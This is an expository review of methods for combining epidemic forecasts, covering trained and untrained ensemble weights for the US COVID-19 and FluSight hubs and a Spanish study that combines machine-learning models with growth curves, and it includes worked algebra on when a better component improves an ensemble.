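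### The weight formula of the US forecasting hubs

Forecasting hubs provide the largest tests of trained weights on real epidemics. Their forecasts come as quantiles, so the weights depend on WIS instead of RMSE. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe the formula that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used:

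wᵢ = exp(−θ·rWISᵢ) / Σ exp(−θ·rWISⱼ)

Here rWIS is the model's recent WIS relative to that of a baseline that repeats the latest count, so a value below 1 is better than the baseline. The parameter θ controls how strongly the weights depend on past accuracy. Each week, the hub tried a range of values and kept the one that would have given the combination the lowest WIS over the recent training window. This is what the formula gives for five models:

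| Relative WIS | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if θ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weight if θ = 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Weight if θ = 5 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The hub later capped each weight at 0.3 by excluding any θ that would give a model a larger weight. In this example, the cap rules out θ = 5. The formula has only one parameter to estimate, however many models there are, which limits the estimation error.

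The same weights can produce a weighted mean or a weighted median. For a weighted median, the forecaster puts the forecasts in order of size and adds up their weights until the sum reaches one half. Suppose the five models, from best to worst, forecast 90, 100, 130, 150 and 160 cases. The ordinary median is 130. With θ = 2, the first two weights already add up to 0.52, so the weighted median is 100. (The hub's software also interpolates between neighbouring forecasts.)

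### Three influenza seasons

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula, with its cap of 0.3, to three seasons of influenza forecasts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects these forecasts through its FluSight project and combines them using the ordinary median. Each season, 26 to 30 teams forecast weekly hospital admissions for the current week and the next three.

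The researchers tested six trained rules: a weighted mean and a weighted median, each with weights based on the previous 2, 4 or 6 weeks. They calculated the weights from the data available at the time, separately for the whole country and for the states and territories. They included a model only if it had a forecast for every week of the training window. The comparison covered 14 weeks in 2022–23, 23 in 2023–24 and 21 in 2024–25.

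The table gives each rule's WIS relative to the untrained median, so values below 1 are better than the CDC's own method:

| | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
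| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.66 |

In every column, at least one trained rule beat the untrained median, but no rule did so in all six columns. This is limited support for training, because one of six rules will often beat the median by chance, and a forecaster would have had to know in advance which one to use.

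The 6-week weighted median was better than the untrained median in the first two seasons, both nationally and in the states, but choosing it for that reason would have given worse forecasts at both levels in 2024–25. That season had several peaks and rapid changes, and the 2-week rules did best. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows may suit volatile seasons and long windows stable ones, but nobody knows at the start of a season which kind it will be.

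The 2-week weighted mean beat the untrained median in five of the six comparisons, but in the sixth its score was more than twice as high. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, all three weighted means had scores 2.3 to 3.6 times as high as the untrained median's. The average absolute errors of their central forecasts were only 36–44% larger, so the rest of the gap came from their stated uncertainty. For the 4-week and 6-week means, the WIS was even higher than the average absolute error, which can happen only if some intervals are extremely wide. This was probably because a few models submitted extreme quantiles. Even with a model's weight capped at 0.3, almost a third of such an excess can enter the mean.

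Training affected the 95% intervals in the states more consistently. All six rules brought the share of outcomes inside these intervals closer to 95% in all three seasons. In 2022–23, for example, the share was 81.2% for the untrained median and 81.5% to 88.4% for the trained rules.

Trained rules are also harder to use in practice because the participating models change from year to year. The CDC can't simply reuse old weights and would have to wait several weeks each season to calculate new ones. In 2022–23, influenza came so early that the researchers couldn't compare all the rules before the peak. They conclude that the untrained median may remain the better choice until some trained rule does well more consistently. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) shows that the FluSight combination was still running that winter, so the test could be repeated on forecasts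 from a fourth season.

### COVID-19 deaths and cases

For COVID-19 in the US, using models' past accuracy to combine their forecasts helped more consistently for deaths than for cases. Ray and colleagues first compared many combination rules on forecasts up to April 2021. Rules trained on past accuracy did better than untrained ones for both cases and deaths. They then chose a version that combined the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and tested it, without further changes, on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. In that period, the trained rules were still better for deaths but worse for cases.

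A few models consistently forecast deaths well, and the weighted median beat the unweighted median in nearly every week. Ray and colleagues think this is because deaths follow cases with a delay, so a model that uses case counts can often predict when deaths will start to rise or fall, in successive waves. Cases had no equally reliable early signal.

The Delta wave shows what went wrong with the case forecasts. In July 2021, only one model in the hub predicted the rapid growth at the start of the wave, and it had by far the best score, so the trained rule gave it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth when the wave began to subside, and within a few weeks it had the worst score of all. Much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave.

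The team also calculated the best weights for each week after the outcomes were known. These changed so much from week to week that one week's best weights were little help in predicting the next week's. The team suggests making weights depend on the phase of the epidemic, so that a model gets more weight in conditions where it has done well before. This requires data from several waves. The adaptive rank-based rule tested on simulated outbreaks works in a similar way.

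These failures led the team to introduce the cap of 0.3. In January 2022, the team recalculated the past forecasts with caps from 0.1 to 1. For cases, caps of 0.2 or 0.3 gave the best scores, and most of the improvement came near the peaks of waves. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or higher made little difference. The team chose the cap after seeing the results, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the results of the earlier test.

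Ray and colleagues also tried separate weights for each horizon, but this brought no substantial gain in the hub. One reason to try such weights with growth curves and machine-learning models is that their errors can grow at different rates.

In Europe, the same trained rules did worse than the ordinary median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so selecting the ten best models overall left some countries with only a few forecasts to combine.

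### A US reassessment that favours performance weights

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about trained weights. They compared 22 models' forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead in 49 states during 2021. Their weights came from a method for combining expert judgements, Cooke's classical model. It gives each model two scores:

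- Calibration measures how well the stated probabilities match the outcomes. For instance, half of the outcomes should fall between the 25% and 75% quantiles.
- Information is higher when the forecast intervals are narrower.

A model's weight is proportional to the product of its calibration and information scores, and models with poor calibration get no weight. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so a model can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow intervals.

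The performance-weighted forecasts were less biased than the median that the CDC used. In a typical state, actual deaths were on average 3% higher than the weighted forecasts and 11% higher than the median. The weighted forecasts were also better calibrated. A statistical test rejected the median's stated probabilities in 12 of the 49 states but did not reject the weighted forecasts' probabilities in any. Chance alone would produce about two or three rejections.

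But the weighted forecasts were less precise, meaning that the ratio of actual to forecast deaths varied more from week to week. The median scored higher in the typical state on the product of calibration and information, at 0.32 against 0.21 for the weighted forecasts. Weighting therefore helps mainly by avoiding badly calibrated forecasts in some states.

The comparison also favoured the weighted combinations, because the team calculated each model's weight from its scores over all the weeks analysed in 2021, then compared the combinations on those same weeks. A forecaster working in 2021 would not have had these scores. The tests by Ray and by Frutos used only past data to set the weights, so they are better evidence of how trained weights perform in practice.

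### Weighting by family

All these rules weight each model separately, so a family with many similar models can still dominate. A simple solution is to average the models within each family first and then average the families. With G families, a model in a family of n models gets a weight of

w = 1 / (G × n)

In the health service's example, this gives the growth curve a weight of ½ and the two machine-learning models ¼ each. These are the same weights as before, but they need no estimate of past accuracy.

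Equal family weights are risky when one family is much less accurate. Take four machine-learning models with an RMSE of 100 and a single growth curve. As in the earlier example with eight models, assume an error correlation of 0.9 within the machine-learning family and 0.2 between the families. The RMSE of the combination is then:

| | Growth curve's RMSE is 100 | Growth curve's RMSE is 200 |
|---|---|---|
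| Equal weight for each model | 83 | 94 |
| Equal weight for each family | 76 | 120 |
| Family averages weighted by inverse squared error | 76 | 93 |

Giving the growth curve half the weight helps when it is as accurate as the other models, because its errors are the most independent, but half is far too much when its error is twice as large. The last row handles both cases by setting the family weights from past errors. This assumes that the forecaster knows those errors exactly, but with two families there is only one weight to estimate.

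Wang and colleagues describe a related method that Aiolfi and Timmermann proposed in 2006. It groups models by their past performance, averages the forecasts in each group and then estimates a weight for each group.

In *A Cluster-Aggregate-Pool (CAP) Ensemble Algorithm*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a method of this kind on 27 influenza models. Each week, their algorithm clusters models whose past scores rise and fall together closely enough. It then picks the model with the best past record from each cluster and combines the chosen models using either equal or trained weights.

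Clustering improved the forecasts' calibration by about 17% with equal weights and 8% with trained weights. Accuracy stayed about the same overall, but it was worse at the start of the season, similar around the peak and better afterwards. Clustering also makes missing forecasts less of a problem, since a cluster drops out only if the forecasts from all its models are missing.

The 27 models formed an average of 23 clusters early in the season but 8 around the peak, so they behaved like a much smaller group when forecasts matter most. The clusters didn't always match the division into statistical and mechanistic models, which is another reason to check the error correlations before treating each type as a family.

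## What the three rules did for COVID-19 forecasts in Spain

The Spanish combination had four models in each family, so it needed no clustering to balance them. Heredia Cacha and colleagues compared the mean, the median and the weighted average on the same forecasts. They also gave the machine-learning models increasing amounts of information while leaving the population models unchanged, so their results show how improving only one family affects the combination.

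### How the test worked

The four machine-learning models and four growth curves forecast daily cases in Spain up to 14 days ahead. The test ran from 2 October to 31 December 2021. The weighted average weighted each model by the inverse of its RMSE over the preceding 30 days.

The machine-learning models ran with four sets of inputs, starting with case counts alone and then adding vaccination, then mobility, then weather. The growth curves used only case counts throughout.

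Some of the team's choices favoured the machine-learning models. The team picked four of them from a larger group after looking at results on both the validation and test sets. It also tried all seven ways of adding vaccination, mobility and weather to the case counts, and kept the three that gave the best results. A forecaster in October 2021 could not have chosen this way. But the machine-learning models learned only from data up to 1 September, while the team refitted the growth curves to the latest 30 days before each forecast.

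### Errors over the whole test

The first table gives the MAPE as a fraction. The population models have the same error in every column because their inputs never changed.

| MAPE | Cases only | + vaccination | + mobility | + weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, mean | 0.599 | 0.557 | 0.517 | 0.505 |
| Machine learning, median | 0.622 | 0.506 | 0.461 | 0.469 |
| Machine learning, weighted | 0.583 | 0.509 | 0.443 | 0.422 |
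| Population, mean | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Population, median | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Population, weighted | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| All eight, mean | 0.342 | 0.350 | 0.344 | 0.347 |
| All eight, median | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.352 | 0.393 |
| All eight, weighted | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.341 |

| RMSE (cases) | Cases only | + vaccination | + mobility | + weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
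| Machine learning, mean | 9,510 | 10,121 | 10,015 | 10,033 |
| Machine learning, median | 9,509 | 10,069 | 9,935 | 9,921 |
| Machine learning, weighted | 9,507 | 9,858 | 9,603 | 9,624 |
| Population, mean | 10,006 | 10,006 | 10,006 | 10,006 |
| Population, median | 9,537 | 9,537 | 9,537 | 9,537 |
| Population, weighted | 9,713 | 9,713 | 9,713 | 9,713 |
| All eight, mean | 9,314 | 9,718 | 9,700 | 9,728 |
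| All eight, median | 9,236 | 9,694 | 9,694 | 9,783 |
| All eight, weighted | 9,201 | 9,482 | 9,428 | 9,471 |

Combining all eight models gave a lower MAPE than combining either family alone, under every rule and with every set of inputs. The improvements in RMSE were much smaller and less consistent. When the machine-learning models had extra inputs, the median of all eight models had a higher RMSE than the median of the population models alone.

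Adding inputs improved the machine-learning models but made the combination of all eight models less accurate. From the smallest to the largest set of inputs, the MAPE of the weighted average fell from 0.583 to 0.422 for the machine-learning models alone but rose from 0.309 to 0.341 for all eight models. Nearly 90% of this rise came with the first addition, vaccination. The MAPE of the eight-model combination rose by about 1% under the mean, 10% under the weighted average and 26% under the median.

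The weighted average with case counts alone was the most accurate combination on both measures. Heredia Cacha and colleagues also describe the weighted average with all inputs as the best combination, but only in a chart that adds the inputs first and then compares the rules.

### Which rule came first

Heredia Cacha and colleagues rank the weighted average first, the median second and the mean third. Their MAPE and RMSE tables each allow nine comparisons of the three rules: four for the machine-learning models, one for the population models and four for all eight models together. This full ranking holds in four of the nine comparisons on MAPE and in seven on RMSE.

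The weighted average performed best fairly reliably in this test, with the lowest MAPE in seven comparisons and the lowest RMSE in eight. But for all eight models, its MAPE was at most 0.008 lower than the next best rule's.

It is much less clear whether the median or the mean is better. When all eight models were combined, the median had the lower MAPE with case counts alone and with case counts plus vaccination. The mean had the lower MAPE with the two larger sets of inputs, and was clearly better with all inputs, at 0.347 against 0.393.

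### Before and during the Omicron wave

During the test period, cases were fairly stable until mid-November and then rose exponentially, which the team attributes to the Omicron variant. The World Health Organization did not name Omicron until 26 November 2021, so an earlier variant probably started the rise. The models may therefore have struggled with the start of a new wave as well as with a new variant.

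The preprint, *Forecasting COVID-19 spreading trough an ensemble of classical and machine learning models*, scores the phases separately:

| | Before Omicron, cases only | Before Omicron, all inputs | During Omicron, cases only | During Omicron, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAPE** | | | | |
| Machine learning, weighted | 0.969 | 0.450 | 0.329 | 0.404 |
| Population, weighted | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.452 | 0.452 |
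| All eight, mean | 0.280 | 0.207 | 0.383 | 0.439 |
| All eight, median | 0.194 | 0.314 | 0.390 | 0.445 |
| All eight, weighted | 0.180 | 0.213 | 0.394 | 0.426 |
| **RMSE** | | | | |
| Machine learning, weighted | 1,814 | 914 | 14,581 | 15,369 |
| Population, weighted | 1,357 | 1,357 | 15,224 | 15,224 |
| All eight, weighted | 498 | 663 | 14,941 | 15,281 |

Before Omicron, combining the two families made the forecasts much more accurate. With case counts as the only input, the average error was 97% for the machine-learning models and 56% for the population models, but the weighted average of all eight models erred by only 18%. Such a large improvement is possible only if the two families usually err in opposite directions, as they did in the calm validation month.

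During the Omicron wave, combining all eight models gave a higher MAPE than combining only the machine-learning models, under all three rules and with all four sets of inputs. At longer horizons, both families now forecast too low. The growth curves were lower still, so including them moved the combined forecast further below the actual values.

The comparison during Omicron was closer on RMSE. The combination did worse than the machine-learning models when those models used only case counts, but less than 2% better when they had extra inputs.

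### Why MAPE fell by half and RMSE hardly at all

With case counts alone, adding the population models to the weighted average cut the MAPE by 47%, from 0.583 to 0.309. The new MAPE was 38% lower than that of the population models, the better family on this measure. The RMSE fell by only 3%, from 9,507 to 9,201 cases.

The results for the two phases explain the difference. The test contained 78 forecasts if the team made one from each possible starting day. The published errors fit a split of 31 before Omicron and 47 during it, or weights of about 40% and 60%. The same split reproduces the figures for both measures, so the RMSE in the tables appears to be an average of the separate forecasts' RMSEs, not a single RMSE calculated over all days.

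| Effect of adding the population models | Before Omicron | During Omicron | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in MAPE | −0.789 | +0.065 | −0.274 |
| Change in RMSE | −1,316 | +360 | −306 |

The entire gain on both measures came from the first phase, before Omicron. Errors in that phase were larger in percentage terms than those during Omicron, so reducing them lowered the MAPE considerably. But they were small in numbers of cases, so reducing them by 1,316 cases per forecast had little effect on an average that also includes errors of almost 15,000 cases. Increased errors during Omicron also cancelled about 40% of that reduction.

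The RMSE may be the more relevant result for a health service planning hospital beds. The combination was most useful when there were few cases and did not help forecast the wave that would have mattered most.

### Why the extra inputs made the combination worse

The team's explanation is that the two families' errors offset each other less when the machine-learning models had more inputs. The machine-learning forecasts were then less often too high, so they compensated for less of the growth curves' underestimation. During Omicron, the extra inputs also made the machine-learning models underestimate more at longer horizons, where the growth curves were already too low.

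These are two different effects, and only the first is a case of better component models producing a worse combination. The next table separates them. It shows how much each phase contributed to the change in MAPE over the whole test when the team went from case counts alone to all inputs:

| | Before Omicron | During Omicron | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, weighted | −0.206 | +0.045 | −0.161 |
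| All eight, mean | −0.029 | +0.034 | +0.005 |
| All eight, weighted | +0.013 | +0.019 | +0.032 |
| All eight, median | +0.048 | +0.033 | +0.081 |

During Omicron, the extra inputs made the machine-learning models less accurate and, as expected, the combination got worse too. This phase accounts for about 60% of the combination's loss of accuracy under the weighted average, 40% under the median and all of it under the mean. The paradox, in which better machine-learning models give a worse combination, appears only before Omicron and only under the weighted average and the median. Under the mean, the combination improved along with the models before Omicron, with its MAPE falling from 0.280 to 0.207.

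The mean improved because the extra inputs reduced the machine-learning errors, which had been too large for the population models to offset. With case counts alone, the mean machine-learning forecast missed by 102% on average before Omicron, and the mean population forecast by 60%. Even if their errors had always had opposite signs, the mean of all eight models would have missed by at least (102 − 60) / 2 = 21%. The extra inputs cut the machine-learning error to 63%, so the two errors could offset each other more fully.

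The median can respond very differently to the same improvement. When the growth curves are all lower than the machine-learning forecasts, the median is halfway between the highest growth curve and the lowest machine-learning forecast. Here is an invented example in which 100 cases occur:

| | Growth curves | Machine-learning models | Mean of all eight | Median of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
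| Cases only | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 140, 180, 220, 260 | 122.5 | 100 |
| All inputs | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 90, 150, 180, 220 | 102.5 | 75 |

Every machine-learning forecast gets closer to the true count, and so does the mean. But the median goes from exactly right to 25 cases too low, because the lowest machine-learning forecast drops from 140 to 90. Something similar may have happened in Spain, where the median lost the most accuracy of the three rules.

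The extra inputs can also change the weights in the weighted average. If they reduce a model's error in the validation month, that model gets more weight during the test, whether or not the improvement lasts.

### How the extra inputs affected the forecasts

Heredia Cacha and colleagues used SHAP values to examine the machine-learning models. These values divide a forecast into contributions from each input, based on how the forecast changes when the input is added or removed. Forecasts tended to be lower when temperatures were higher and, less strongly, when more first vaccine doses had been given. Mobility, rainfall and second doses showed no clear relationship with the forecasts.

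The team suggests that mobility data can mislead a model because governments restrict travel when cases are rising, and cases then keep rising for a while. Vaccination campaigns also often speed up during a wave. A model can learn these patterns from past data without learning how travel or vaccination affects infection.

The relationship the models had learned between vaccination and cases seems to have held up especially poorly during the Omicron phase. Adding vaccination data in that phase raised the MAPE of the weighted machine-learning forecast from 0.329 to 0.417. Adding mobility and weather data then lowered it only slightly, to 0.405 and 0.404. The team points out that Omicron was more resistant to vaccines, so the same level of vaccination was now associated with more cases.

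Before Omicron, the extra inputs helped the machine-learning models a lot. The full set gave the best results in this phase except under the median, where the models did slightly better without weather data (0.520 against 0.536), although Heredia Cacha and colleagues write that the full set was always the best.

### Attempts that failed

The team also tried stacking, with a random forest as the meta-model. They trained it on the validation set, giving it the eight forecasts for one day at a time. In most tests, stacking did worse than the simple mean.

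Training a separate meta-model for each of the 14 days made no difference. Giving one meta-model the forecasts for all 14 days at once made the results worse, which the team attributes to noise from redundant information.

Heredia Cacha and colleagues attribute the problem to the small validation set, but the choice of meta-model probably added to it. A random forest can't predict values higher than those in its training data, so one trained on a single calm month could not have followed the Omicron wave even if all eight component models had predicted it perfectly. A regression that assigns weights to the component models would not have had this limit.

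The team also tried giving each model a separate weight for each day ahead, so that the weights of the machine-learning models could fall as the horizon lengthened. The separate weights were sometimes better and sometimes worse than a single weight per model. The team kept the simpler method but expects separate weights to do better with a longer validation set.

Several changes to the inputs also failed to improve accuracy. The team smoothed the mobility data over seven days, replaced new vaccinations with the running total, and added the speed and acceleration of each input to help the models recognise trends. It also tried choosing each input's delay by how strongly the delayed data correlated with cases, but this correlation did not reliably predict which delay worked best.

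### Results for the 17 regions

In most of Spain's 17 autonomous communities, combining the population growth models with the machine-learning models that used all inputs gave a lower MAPE than either family alone, whichever rule the team used. The improvement was particularly clear in Aragón, Cantabria, Castile and León, Castile-La Mancha, Catalonia and the Basque Country.

The machine-learning models did better in Madrid, Castile-La Mancha and La Rioja, while the population models did better in Cantabria, Castile and León, and Catalonia. This is a practical reason to combine the two types of model, since a forecaster might not have known which to choose for each region.

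But the 17 regions are not independent tests, because they went through the same wave at about the same time and the vaccination data were national. The regional results also cover only the largest set of inputs, so they can't show whether extra inputs also made the combination worse in the regions.

### How much the Spanish test can prove

The test covers one country for three months. The 78 possible forecasts include only six that don't overlap, about three in each phase. The team gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for the differences between rules. With so little independent data, a gap as small as that between the weighted average (0.309) and the median (0.312) could easily be due to chance. The much larger gains from combining the families before Omicron are less likely to be due to chance, but they come from a single six-week period.

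The change of phase also makes the averages difficult to interpret. The combination would have looked better in a test with a longer calm period and worse in one with more weeks of rapid growth. The 1% rise under the mean rule, for example, combines a 26% improvement before Omicron with a 15% deterioration during it.

The published tables include no simple baseline, such as repeating the latest count. An average error of 31% is much lower than that of either family alone, but without a baseline it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from forecasting skill and how much from the weakness of the separate families. This is a serious gap because most combinations of COVID-19 forecasts tested by Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee failed to beat a naive baseline at 14 days.

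The models forecast confirmed cases, which depend on how many people take a test. Heredia Cacha and colleagues warn that holidays can change testing patterns, and their test period ended on 31 December, just after Christmas.

### Later tests of similar combinations

Han, Apio and colleagues (2025), in *An ensemble approach improves the prediction of the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined two machine-learning models with four statistical models and one mechanistic model in South Korea. They used no growth curves. They compared the mean, weights based on inverse errors, and stacking.

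On unsmoothed data, stacking did best among the combinations, unlike in Spain. The table gives the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all true values:

| | Best single model | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cases | 0.244 | 0.235 |
| Daily deaths | 0.172 | 0.118 |
| Patients in intensive care | 0.022 | 0.019 |

The meta-model, a support vector machine, learned from more than eight months of data, compared with one month in Spain. But the test lasted only seven days, from 15 to 21 September 2022, so the results are weak evidence for stacking. With case counts smoothed over seven days, the mean had the lowest error of the combinations (0.060), but a single statistical model did slightly better (0.058).

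Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on one week of US data. Combinations accounted for 13 of the 30 first and second places on unsmoothed data and 21 on smoothed data, compared with 18 and 13 in South Korea. Four of the 11 candidates were combinations, so they would have had about 11 places by chance.

A later US study included growth curves but no machine-learning models. In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) combined ten models, including Gompertz and Richards curves, two mechanistic models and several statistical ones. They tested them in 12 settings, which covered three COVID-19 waves and varied in forecast horizon and amount of data.

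Weights based on inverse WIS gave an average WIS of 24,915, less than 2% below the 25,381 for equal weights. Each rule scored better in six of the 12 settings. The best of several adaptive rules, which shift weight towards models with low recent errors, had an average WIS of 24,439. Simple exponential smoothing had a lower RMSE than every combination, at 37,794 cases compared with 40,029 for the inverse-WIS weights and 41,220 for equal weights.

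Karami and colleagues weighted the models by how closely they fitted recent data, not by past forecast errors, and a growth curve can fit well but forecast badly. Their results therefore don't rule out larger gains from weights like those in Spain, which were based on forecasts of a held-back month. Neither the Korean nor the US study combined growth curves with machine learning, as the Spanish study did.

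## Checking whether a better component improves the combination

In Spain, before the Omicron wave, extra data made the machine-learning models more accurate but made two of the three combinations worse. A more accurate model can worsen a combination if its errors stop offsetting those of the other models or start to resemble them. A forecaster can usually fix the first problem but often not the second, so it helps to know which has occurred.

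### Lost cancellation

Suppose again that 100 cases occur, a growth curve forecasts 80 and a machine-learning model forecasts 130. Their mean is 105, an error of 5. Replacing the machine-learning model with a better one that forecasts 105 cuts that component's error from 30 to 5, but the mean drops to 92.5, so its error rises to 7.5.

If e₁ is the error of the machine-learning model and e₂ that of the growth curve, the error of the mean is (e₁ + e₂) / 2. With e₂ fixed at −20, the mean is most accurate when e₁ is +20:

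| Machine-learning forecast | Its error | Mean | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | +30 | 105 | +5 |
| 120 | +20 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | +10 | 95 | −5 |
| 105 | +5 | 92.5 | −7.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 | −10 |

Improving the machine-learning forecast from 130 to 120 makes the mean more accurate. Improving it further makes the mean less accurate again, and once the forecast falls below 110, the mean is worse than it was at the start. A perfect machine-learning forecast would double the mean's original error.

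New weights repair the damage. If the machine-learning model has weight w, the combined error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, which is zero when

w = −e₂ / (e₁ − e₂)

This gives the old model a weight of 20/50 = 0.4 and the new one a weight of 20/25 = 0.8, so the new combined forecast is 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 80 = 100. Inverse-RMSE weights would be the same in this example, so a forecaster who updates them makes this correction automatically. The correction works only if the two errors have opposite signs. If the new model forecast 95, both forecasts would be too low, and the best choice would be to drop the growth curve.

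### Lost independence

Suppose two unbiased models have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1. Equal weights minimize the combined error variance, which is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. One model's error variance then falls to 0.81, but its error correlation with the other model rises to 0.8. This could happen if its developers added data that the other model already uses.

To find the best possible combination, write c for the covariance r·s₁s₂ and D for s₁² + s₂² − 2c. The variance of the combined error is

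V(w) = s₂² − 2w(s₂² − c) + w²D

Inserting the optimal weight w\* = (s₂² − c) / D gives

**V(w\*) = s₂² − (s₂² − c)² / D = (s₁²s₂² − c²) / D**

In the example, c is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 and D is 0.81 + 1 − 1.44 = 0.37. The optimal weight of the improved model is 0.76, and the lowest possible variance of the combination is (0.81 − 0.5184) / 0.37 = 0.79, barely below the improved model's own variance of 0.81. Before the change, the combination was much better than either model.

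The outcome depends on how much the correlation rises:

| Correlation after the improvement | Variance with equal weights | Variance with optimal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

A 19% reduction in one model's error variance therefore pays off only if the correlation stays below about 0.12.

### When an improvement must help

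One condition covers both examples. With E for the average over many forecasts, the mean squared error of the combination is

w²E(e₁²) + (1 − w)²E(e₂²) + 2w(1 − w)E(e₁e₂)

Replacing the first model leaves the middle term unchanged. At the same weights, the combination therefore improves only if

**w × (fall in E(e₁²)) > 2(1 − w) × (rise in E(e₁e₂))**

For the mean, the fall in the model's squared error has to exceed twice the rise in the average product of the two errors:

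| | Fall in the model's squared error | Twice the rise in the product | Change in the squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cancellation | 900 − 25 = 875 | 2 × (−100 + 600) = 1,000 | +31.25 |
| Lost independence | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 2 × (0.72 − 0) = 1.44 | +0.31 |

A more accurate component therefore always improves the combination if the average product of the components' errors doesn't rise. This holds for any fixed weights between 0 and 1, as long as the new component has some weight. It also holds if the forecaster switches to the new optimal weights, since these can't do worse than the old ones.

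For unbiased models, there is another guarantee. The formula for V(w\*) can be turned upside down:

1 / V(w\*) = [1/s₁² + 1/s₂² − 2r/(s₁s₂)] / (1 − r²)

If r stays the same and is less than s₂/s₁, the right-hand side grows as s₁ shrinks. The first model's optimal weight is positive under the same condition, r < s₂/s₁. So if a model with a positive optimal weight becomes more accurate without becoming more correlated with the other, the best combination improves too.

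The product of the errors matters more in larger combinations. Changing one model improves a mean of N models only if that model's squared error falls by more than 2(N − 1) times the rise in the average product of its error and the mean error of the others. The multiplier is 2 with two models and 14 with eight.

### Why better models may become more alike

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* proposes that epidemic forecasting models often lose their independence. Developers tune each model to minimise its own error, most models use the same surveillance data, and organisers often base weights on the same error scores. Among selected models that forecast cases for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the average correlation between models' errors was about 0.60. When the researchers sorted the models into four clusters, the average within clusters was 0.91. They did not test whether tuning caused this similarity,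 and unexpected changes in the epidemic that affected many models at once could also explain part of it.

The cost of such correlations is easy to estimate. The hub's median model had an average error of 87% of a simple baseline's. If 28 unbiased models were all this accurate, with an error correlation of 0.60, their mean would have an error of about

0.87 × √(0.6 + 0.4/28) = 0.68

The hub's actual combined forecast scored 0.66, and the best single model scored 0.67. The match is partly luck, since these scores are for deaths and the correlations are for cases.

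In its illustration, the paper overstates how much independence would reduce error. It calculates that combining 28 independent models, each with 95% of the baseline's error, would cut the error to 3% of the baseline's. But averaging divides the variance by 28, so it divides the typical error only by the square root of 28, and the figure should be about 18%. That would still be far better than what the hub achieved.

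As one remedy, the paper suggests training new models with a penalty for errors that resemble those of the existing combination. It adds that these models must still beat a naive forecast.

### The replacement test

The formulas need error correlations that forecasters rarely know precisely. A more direct method is to replay past forecasts with the old component and then with the new one:

1. Choose a series of past forecast dates and go through them in time order. On each date, refit every model using only the data that existed then, before any later revisions.
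2. Make forecasts with the old component, the new component and all the other models.
3. Re-estimate biases and weights from errors that a forecaster would already have known. With data up to 28 February, for example, the latest complete 14-day forecast is the one from 14 February.
4. Combine the forecasts in four ways: the old component with its own weights, the new component with the old weights, the new component with re-estimated weights, and both components together with re-estimated weights.
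5. Compare the combined errors on the same dates, separately for each horizon and for calm and changing periods.
6. Repeat the comparison after correcting each component's bias.

If the new component makes the combination worse with the old weights but better with new ones, the problem was that its errors no longer cancelled those of the other components as well. If the combination is still worse after reweighting and bias correction, the likely cause is that the new component's errors are less independent of the others', although poor weights estimated from a short record can have the same effect.

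Including both components is useful because a forecaster doesn't have to choose between them, although each extra weight is another number to estimate.

Comparing the periods separately matters because an overall average can hide opposite effects, as it did in Spain. The forecaster should define the periods before looking at the results. If the combination will use different components in different periods, the definition can rely only on what is known on the forecast date, such as the growth in cases over the past two weeks.

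Forecasters should treat small differences with caution, because even a long record may contain only two or three waves. Those who try many candidates should also hold back one wave to test the one they select.

### Correcting biases before averaging

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 worked perfectly in the first example because the errors never varied. Suppose instead that both models' errors scatter around their biases with a standard deviation of 20 cases and no correlation. The RMSE of the combination is then:

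| | Old machine-learning model (bias +30) | New machine-learning model (bias +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Weights that cancel the bias | 14.4 | 16.5 |
| Best possible weights | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Subtract each bias, then use equal weights | 14.1 | 14.1 |

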